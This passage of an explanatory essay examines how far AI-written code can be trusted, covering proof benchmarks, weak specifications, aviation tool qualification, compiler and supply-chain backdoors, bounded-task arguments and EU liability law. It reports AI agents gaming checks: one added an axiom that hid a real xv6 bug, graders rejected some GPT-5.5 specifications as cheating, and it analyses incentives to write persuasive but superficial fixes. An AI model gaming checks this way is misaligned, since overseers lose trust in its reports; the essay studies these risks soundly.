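| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models could easily write code but had trouble proving it correct. They were improving quickly. On an older benchmark that asks only for proofs of existing Dafny programs, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts every program that at least one model verified.

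Most of these tasks concerned a single function, but *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 whole projects to write and verify in Lean, with 90 minutes for each. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. There were ten projects that no agent completed, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for the proofs.

GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications overall. Projects had 63 specifications on average. If failures were spread evenly and independently, the chance of completing such a project would be 0.873<sup>63</sup>, or about one in 5,000. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the projects, so its failures must have been concentrated in the harder projects.

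In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications but was less efficient. This was legitimate because the specifications did not require speed. In released software, though, a slow but provably correct function could be a fault that appears under load.

Experts working with agents have gone much further than 90-minute tests. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. The proof took 102 days and has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor it runs on.

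The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If the user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers every possible timing of up to eight processor cores and sudden power failures. It applies to the finished binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

The theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, so a system that never did would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The proof also doesn't rule out data leaking from one program to another, and ruling that out would be essential on a server with many customers.

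The agents needed a lot of supervision. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in the paper, and they found the agents poor at inventing useful abstractions. One agent that could not complete a proof changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The axiom hid a real bug that the agent had not noticed. An automatic job in the project lists every axiom the main theorem depends on, which makes such shortcuts much easier to spot.

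*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another project, which moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One expert managed many agents at once and sent them 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

AI agents first translated the definitions and the statements to be proved. The translation built without errors, but when other agents compared it with the original, they found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become "True". A checker accepts a proof of "True" immediately, so these theorems would have passed without proving anything. Review and repair used about 59% of the project's recorded tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

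The team then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, and those compiled with the improved Rocq version ran in 2.3% less. With one trial of each, the difference may be partly luck. More importantly here, the main theorem still held after both sets of changes. A machine could therefore confirm, without anyone reading the new code, that the compiler still translated programs correctly after an agent had rewritten parts of it.

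### When the specification is wrong

A checker compares the code with the specification, not with what the customer wanted. If the specification for finding the largest payment required only that the result be at least as large as every payment, a program that added all the payments together would satisfy it.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Moonwell's mistake was similar, because a proof that the oracle followed its new configuration would have succeeded.

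Experts also miss such gaps. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfied it because it required every element of the result to be in both lists without requiring the result to include every shared element. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), a tool called IronSpec found ten faulty specifications in six verified Dafny systems, each of which would have let a wrong program pass.

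Newer models make similar mistakes. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the two numbers in each pair could share no factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs where both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

Letting a model derive the specification from the code is risky, because if the specification describes what faulty code does, the fault will count as correct behavior. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a written requirement together with code that did not meet it. Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a correct specification.

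In the vericoding study, researchers judged that about 9% of a sample of successful solutions had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but proved something other than what the original task was meant to require.

An agent that writes the code, the specification and the proof sets the standard its own code must meet. An author who wants to pass the checks has an incentive to exploit a weak specification or write one, so the vericoding researchers stopped models from changing the specifications. In *Vero*, the graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications as cheating.

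*DafnyCert* looks for weak specifications by making small changes to a program and keeping the altered versions that still pass verification. If the original and an altered version give different results for the same input, the specification allows both, and a person can decide whether it should.

Claimcheck uses two language models. One translates the specification into plain English without access to the original request, so the request can't influence the translation. The other compares the translation with the request. On Dafny programs, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the faulty cases and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones.

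At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 specifications were faulty, claimcheck would flag all but five or six of them. It would also flag about 75 of the 900 correct ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false alarms. It would probably do worse in practice, because the faults in the test were deliberate changes to short textbook programs.

Somebody who knows what the software is for still has to read the specification. This is easier than reading the code when the specification is much shorter and clearer, as it is for a compiler or a sorting function. It may be only slightly easier for an accounting program, whose specification would have to include tax rules, file formats and customers' changing wishes. Proofs are therefore more promising for the parts of such a program with the most dangerous permissions. For example, a short theorem that an export never contains another customer's accounts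 would be useful even if nobody specified the rest of the program.

### When a tool needs its own evidence

Aircraft makers have long had to decide when engineers may rely on a tool without checking its output. The industry body RTCA published their main software standard, DO-178C, in 2011, and American and European regulators accept it. The standard requires more evidence for software whose failure could have worse effects.

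| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The objectives include linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, someone other than the author must meet 30 of the objectives, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

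DO-178C requires engineers to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this at five levels of rigour. The level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and what the tool could get wrong. A tool that could put an error into flight software needs stronger evidence than one that could only fail to find an error.

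If an agent writes Level A flight software and engineers verify the code as fully as they would a person's, they don't need to qualify the agent. To skip some of that verification, they would have to qualify the agent at the highest level, which requires about as much rigour as Level A software itself. Its developers would have to write down what the agent must do, trace each requirement to the part of the agent that meets it and test the result. Nobody knows how to trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a language model. The agent may also give different answers to the same request, and its provider may replace the model every few months.

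An AI reviewer also needs qualification if its approval lets engineers drop other checks on Level A software, though at a less demanding level. A proof checker is a much better candidate for qualification because it can be small, it gives the same result every time, and engineers can test it thoroughly. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, allows formal proofs to replace some tests.

Aviation regulators have said more about AI inside aircraft than about AI that writes aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, both from 2024, mainly cover systems that contain trained models. Neither offers a practical way to qualify a general-purpose coding agent. Under the existing rules, engineers may use such an agent, but its output doesn't count toward certification until something else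 has verified it.

Meeting DO-178C's objectives doesn't establish a failure rate, and the scheme relies on engineers correctly judging how bad a failure could be. It is also too expensive for most commercial software. But an ordinary company could cheaply adopt its central rule by listing the checks it has dropped because an AI tool now does them and asking what evidence it has that the tool does them well.

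### Whether the reviewed source is the program that runs

Even a perfect review of the source code is of little use if the machines run different code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, demonstrated this with a three-step trick in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

1. Change the C compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the translated version.
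2. Add another change that makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler it produces.
3. Compile this altered compiler once, then restore its original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong. But the old compiler inserts the hidden code into each new compiler it builds, and each new compiler adds the secret password to the login program.

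The attack matters even for verified software. Building the Lean version of CompCert requires an ordinary C compiler, which Wang and colleagues include among the parts users must trust. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided having to trust the compiler that built xv6 by proving their theorem about the finished binary, though the proof checker is itself a compiled program.

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. Let *s* be the compiler's source code and *c* the suspect compiler, supposedly made by using *c* itself to compile *s*. An engineer first compiles *s* with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile *s* again. If the build process is deterministic and *c* was made as claimed, the final result should match *c* bit for bit. The test misses a trap in *c* only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching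 one.

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 exploited a different gap between the public source and the released program. It appears to have been the work of people, not AI. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to this widely used compression library and became one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then included a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers.

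The harmful code was hidden in the public repository, in files that looked like test data. But the build script that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors used to make their packages. Building the program from the repository would not have triggered the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The affected versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux by then, and the damage could have been far worse if the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months.

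Reproducible builds are one response to this gap. Developers remove anything that would make two builds of the same source differ, such as the time of the build or the order in which the computer lists files. Independent people can then build the program and check that they get exactly the same package. If a build server has added something that isn't in the source, the packages won't match.

The choice of source for a rebuild matters. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. The mismatch between the archive and the repository would have appeared only if someone had compared the two or built from both.

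SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021, is a set of standards for recording how software was built. A build record names the source version, the system that built it and a cryptographic fingerprint of the resulting package. The first build level requires such a record. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, so that others can detect changes. The third requires stronger isolation, so that one build can't interfere with another or get at the signing key.

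If such a service had built the XZ archive, and users had insisted on a record showing that the source was the public repository, the extra script would have had to be in that repository, where others could have seen it, though they might still have missed it. Jia Tan also had the authority to approve changes, so a signed record could have accurately described a malicious release.

Build records establish where a package came from. If investigators trace a weakness to one agent's change, they can use the records to find which released packages contain it. But the records don't establish that a package is safe. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published could have carried a valid signature and an accurate account of its origin and still behaved the same way.

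| Method | What it can show | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a program | The code meets its specification for every input the specification covers | The specification, the checker, the compiler and the machine |
| Proof-carrying code | A program obeys the recipient's policy, whoever wrote it | The policy, the checker and the description of the machine |
| Verified compiler | The translation preserves what the source program means | The source program, the unverified stages and the models of the language and processor |
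| Tool qualification | Engineers have gathered evidence that a tool is fit for a stated use | That evidence, the stated use and the judgement of how severe a failure could be |
| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler's binary matches its source | The source, and the absence of a matching trap in the other compiler |
| Reproducible build | Independent builders get the same package from the same source | The source and any tools the builders share |
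| Signed build record | Which source and build service produced a package | The source, the build service and its signing key |

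## Is software engineering a bounded task?

The more harm a piece of code could do if it were wrong, the more of this evidence it needs. Nobody would commission a proof for a script they plan to soon delete. If software engineering were a bounded task, most code would need little more than a working sandbox and a brief review. People disagree about whether it is bounded, partly because they draw the boundary in different places.

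### Workspace, consequences and deployment

The workspace boundary covers whatever the agent can touch while it works. By this measure, repairing the export button is bounded, because the agent can damage only its own copy of the project. The consequences boundary covers everything the agent's product could do later. Software runs banks and ventilators, so by this measure software engineering is one of the least bounded kinds of work. The deployment boundary also covers later effects, but only those a particular product could have in the place where it will run, with the permissions it will have there. Within this boundary, the repaired button could leak customers' accounts but not stop a ventilator.

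Benchmarks such as SWE-bench end when the tests pass, so they adopt the workspace boundary without arguing for it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best argument for something close to this boundary. It argues that even very advanced AI can take the form of services and need not be a single agent with its own goals. A service typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The main example is translation, where text goes in, a translation comes out and the job ends. A translation system may need to know a great deal about chemistry or psychology, but if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. Writing code looks similar, since a request and a repository go in and changed lines come out.

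Drexler also discusses engineering design, which is closer to programming. In his scheme, AI systems turn a client's wishes into a specification, generate candidate designs and test them in simulation. People, helped by other AI systems, then compare the designs and decide which to use. No part of the process pursues a goal about the state of the world, so an agent that worked this way, however capable, would have no use for a backdoor.

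This is a good argument against expecting sabotage, but an agent with no interest in the world can still leave a multiplication out of a price feed. "Bounded results" is also ambiguous, since the result could be the file the service delivers or what happens when a machine runs it. Drexler doesn't claim that what happens when the file runs is bounded. He separates basic AI research from the development of applications, which he expects to have direct effects on the human world, and he leaves the risks of applications for another discussion. Software a company releases to customers is an application in this sense. He also counts monitoring and upgrading as part of development, so his version of the task would end well after the merge.

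In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little. The outcome then depends on the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, they can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

Suppose a system makes *T* decisions. Let *ρ* be the most that any one of them could cost, and *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on the results of a given one. Christiano's aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that reliably does what people want, below a constant times

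*ρk*√*T*.

The average loss per decision is then at most about *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. A coding agent that writes thousands of small, easily reversed changes could fit this description well if its developers learn quickly which changes were bad.

Latent faults make that last condition hard to meet. The loss from any decision is at most *ρ*, so if we ignore the constant, the bound improves on that limit only when √*T* is larger than *k*. With a delay of 100 changes, that happens after 10,000 changes. But if a company merges 1,000 changes a week and faults take six months to appear, *k* is 26,000, and the bound becomes informative only after 676 million changes, or 13,000 years. The bound is probably looser than it needs to be, so this figure isn't a forecast, but it shows how badly slow feedback weakens the promise to correct mistakes as they appear.

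Christiano recognises that people may not learn for years which decision was best. He would settle for a system that does as well as can be expected given what people know at the time. For code, this means judging a change before its faults appear, which review and testing can do only within limits. He also warns that many low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if things get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

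He introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate one part of a research problem, and he doesn't say that programming belongs in it. But his *ρ* includes a decision's later effects, so an agent's changes are low-stakes only if the released code can't do much harm before somebody corrects it.

Safety engineers and lawmakers mostly use the deployment boundary. Aviation's severity levels depend on what a failure would do to the aircraft, regardless of how the engineers wrote the code. Under the European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), courts judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use and the other products people are likely to use with it.

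This is the most useful of the three boundaries, because a label meant to guide trust has to differ between code for a chart and code for a pacemaker. But it requires information the developer may not have. The author of a library doesn't know every program that will include it, and an operator can give an old program new permissions years later. A label that was correct at the merge can therefore become wrong even if the code doesn't change.

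### Does the decision to merge break the chain?

A careless approval limits the effects of an agent's code no more than having no approval at all. Those who call software engineering a bounded task can argue that a person's decision to merge the code separates the agent's work from whatever happens next. This is often true of blame, since someone who merges code without reading it is responsible for the result, perhaps more so than someone who read it carefully and missed a fault.

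For a decision to limit the effects, the person making it must be able to recognise and reject a change that could do serious harm. This doesn't always require understanding the code, but the more the code is permitted to do, the more that person has to understand. A developer who knows that a script will run once, on a copy of the data and without a network connection, can approve it without knowing how it works, because the machine limits what it can do. A developer approving a price feed has to know how the code calculates prices and what other programs will do with them. Moonwell's token holders made a real decision when they voted for the faulty change, but they could vote without knowing either of these things.

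The agent's training also affects how much a human decision is worth. Drexler discusses a related problem in which an AI system trained on the results of its advice can score better by making that advice more persuasive. He suggests scoring the results conditional on the client accepting the advice, so that the chance of acceptance doesn't affect the score.

Suppose an agent can offer a thorough repair, worth 10 to the project if merged, with a frank note about what it might break. The note makes the reviewer cautious, so the chance of approval is 60%. The agent can also offer a superficial repair, worth 8 if merged, with a reassuring note and a 95% chance of approval. The expected value is 6 for the thorough repair and 7.6 for the superficial one, so training on results favours the superficial repair. Scoring that assumes the reviewer approves favours the thorough repair, by 10 to 8. A developer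 who rewards the agent only for getting changes merged ignores the value of the repair.

Drexler expects competition to favour appealing advice. He also thinks human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, because a system can give people what they think they want and still do harm.

### Human programmers' code also acts later

Every programmer's code has effects after the programmer stops working, and people wrote most of the faulty code in the best-documented failures, so delayed effects aren't peculiar to AI. This implies that human programming isn't bounded by the workspace either, so it doesn't support calling software engineering a bounded task. Companies already account for these delayed effects by checking who they hire, restricting who can merge code and keeping engineers on call for when something breaks. AI agents should therefore get at least as much scrutiny as people.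 Whether they need more depends on how they differ from people.

Agents produce more code than people do, so even if they make mistakes no more often, they add more faults and leave reviewers less time for each change. Their weaknesses are also less varied, because a single model brings the same ones to every part of a company's code, while a hundred programmers have partly different habits.

Accountability is harder to compare. A programmer can often explain a faulty function months later, and may lose a job over it. An agent's session has ended by then, a new session may have no record of it, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. But a company can keep a complete log of an agent's session, which it can't do for a programmer's thoughts. If the model is still available, the company can also give it the same task a thousand times to find out how often the mistake recurs. It has these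 advantages only if it keeps the logs for as long as it runs the code.

### Most code does little harm

This is probably true, but nobody has published a good count of where AI-written code goes. The available figures are counts of lines, commits or pull requests, and they don't separate test scripts from payment systems. Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew much less than coding activity, which suggests that a lot of the extra code never reaches users but doesn't show what the rest can do.

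Even if nearly all AI-written code is harmless, the exceptions could account for nearly all the risk. Suppose that 99 out of 100 changes could each cause at most $100 in damage, and the other could cause $1 million. If each change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing its full damage, the expected damage is at most $9.90 for the 99 changes combined and $1,000 for the other one.

The objection justifies using the label for the 99 changes if somebody can tell which they are. Suppose strict checks would remove all the risk from a dangerous change, but the team mistakes one dangerous change in ten for a harmless one. The expected cost of those mistakes is $100 per 100 changes, still ten times that of all the harmless changes combined. For most teams, sorting changes more accurately may be worth more than reading every change a little more carefully.

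### Who answers for released code

The Linux kernel has an explicit policy on AI-written code. It came out of a 2025 kernel maintainers' meeting, where human accountability for every patch was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a policy, promised to write one but did not commit to enforcing it.

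The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. Only a person can add it, and that person must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. An agent looking for bugs must try to reproduce any that aren't trivial, test its fix and state what it couldn't test. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

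The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also require contributors "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". This is a stricter standard for how much a decider must understand than most companies could set. Maintainers can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, although the contributor could have an AI model draft the replies.

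Kernel patches written with AI help must carry an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first included the model's name and version. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the name and version with "LLM", because the names gave AI companies free advertising and were of little use to developers. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked whether there was a consensus for the change. He noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags altogether, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy". A later version of the rules uses the shorter tag. If researchers discover that a model tends to introduce a particular fault, developers won't be able to use the shorter tags to find that model's patches.

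The kernel's rules establish whose name goes on a change, but they provide no compensation for anyone the change harms. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people for certain kinds of damage from defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers were not careless. After a correction that the EU published on 7 May 2026, the directive covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

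Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August, according to that month's update of *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (The Legal 500, 2026).

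The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else develop it or puts their name on it. The company that sells the accounting program is therefore liable for the export button, whether an agent or a person repaired it, and its licence terms can't exclude that liability towards an injured person. It is less clear whether the company that supplied the coding agent is liable. The agent isn't a component of the accounting program, so a claimant would probably have to argue that the agent itself was a defective product.

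Several rules address latent faults. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if software or updates under the manufacturer's control caused the defect, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The overall limit is ten years, or 25 for personal injuries that are slow to appear.

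Another defence protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A company that merely failed to run a realistic load test would probably not qualify, because someone could have discovered the defect by running one.

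Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes one of these excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. German courts will also be able to order outside software providers to disclose evidence, although A&O Shearman notes that providers can withhold trade secrets. Such an order might cover an AI company's record of the session in which an agent wrote the faulty code.

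The Directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property not used solely for work or data not used for work at all. A business that loses a day's email can't claim under it and has to rely on its contract or other laws. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that source code by itself doesn't count as a product and that the rules exclude free, open-source software outside commercial activity. A volunteer who merges an agent's patch into a free library is therefore generally not liable under the Directive, but a company that builds the library into a commercial product may be.

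Britain may follow. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI systems. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the government will decide whether to legislate after a final report expected in late 2027.

A separate European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report certain security problems. The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must give a warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).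 The final report is due 14 days after a remedy is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. These deadlines can shorten the time that other users remain exposed, but they don't help with a fault nobody has noticed, because manufacturers have to report a problem only after they learn of it.

### Does liability prevent harm?

Liability can prevent harm if the prospect of paying for it makes a company more careful. Suppose a load test costs *C* and reduces the chance of a loss *L* by *d*. If the company expects to bear a share *s* of the loss, the test pays for itself when

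*C* < *sdL*.

A $50,000 test that reduces the chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point saves an expected $100,000. A company that would bear the whole loss should run the test, but one that would bear only 30% of it saves an expected $30,000 and has a financial reason to skip the test. The Directive raises *s* for injuries to people but does little about business losses, which make up most of the known cost of the outages described earlier.

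A company also can't pay more than it owns. If it has $1 million, the most it can lose in this example is a tenth of the damage, so the test is worth only $10,000 to it. The Directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate the victims of insolvent companies, but these don't make the company more careful.

When a company can't find a fault at any reasonable cost, liability may still lead it to release the code more slowly or give it fewer permissions. Otherwise, liability only determines who pays. It can't make a task bounded, because that requires limiting the effects in advance. Similarly, responsibility under the kernel's rules gives contributors a reason to read carefully but doesn't give them more time to do it.

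### Five questions about four products

To judge whether the label "bounded" fits a particular product, a team can ask what permissions the code will have, how many machines will run it, how long they will run it, how easily its effects can be undone and how easily it can be checked. The first four questions help to estimate Christiano's *ρ*, the most harm that one bad change could do. The fifth concerns the chance of catching the change in time.

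Suppose the same agent writes four products in the same sandbox. These are typical answers.

| | Throwaway analysis script | Internal dashboard | Patch to a widely used library | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads a copy of some data | Reads company databases | Whatever each program that uses the library may do | Holds and moves other people's money |
| Machines | One | A few servers | Perhaps millions, mostly unknown to the author | Many, but all carry out the same transactions |
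| Running time | Minutes | Years | Years, especially where nobody installs updates | Until somebody replaces it, if the design allows that |
| Undoing the effects | Throw away the chart | Restore the old version, though decisions based on wrong figures remain | Publish a fix and wait for others to install it | Often impossible once money has moved |
| Checking | Compare a few results with known totals | Compare the figures with the original records | Hard, because programs use the library in different ways | Feasible for short code with clear rules, much harder for outside prices |

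The label "bounded task" fits the script as long as the analyst keeps only the chart and checks it before anyone relies on it. Drexler observes that a system that only gives answers still affects the world through the people who act on them. A chart that a hospital uses to set drug doses needs the same care as any other medical evidence, even if the script that produced it ran for only ten seconds.

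Whether building the dashboard counts as bounded depends on how the company sets it up. A slow query could tie up a database that the company's online shop also needs. If the dashboard reads from a separate copy, the worst likely result is a wrong figure that misleads managers for months, which can be expensive but can usually be corrected. If somebody adds a refund button three years later, the dashboard can move money and the agent's original code may determine who gets a refund, so the earlier assessment no longer applies.

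The author of a library patch can't set such limits. If programs with permissions *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on all include the library, the patch could end up using any permission in

*D*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *D<sub>n</sub>*,

and the author knows only a few of the programs. Each operator can restrict their own program, which bounds the patch's effects there but nowhere else. The work therefore demands a lot of trust, even if the patch is three lines long and the agent wrote it in a minute.

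A smart contract may be the easiest of the four to check thoroughly, because the code is often short and some of its rules are precise. A proof could establish that nobody can withdraw more than their balance. But running the contract on thousands of machines doesn't protect against a fault in its code, because they all follow the same instructions. If the proof didn't cover the fault, the money may be gone before anyone can respond. An employer who would happily let a stranger with a poor reputation write the script shouldn't let that stranger write the contract on the same terms.

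How bounded a coding task is depends partly on how the team deploys the code. Suppose a team caps total deposits in a new smart contract at $10,000 for the first few months, and no other contract relies on it. Depositors can then lose at most $10,000 to a fault, so writing the contract is a fairly well-bounded task. If the team raises the cap to $10 million, it needs far stronger evidence that the same code is correct.
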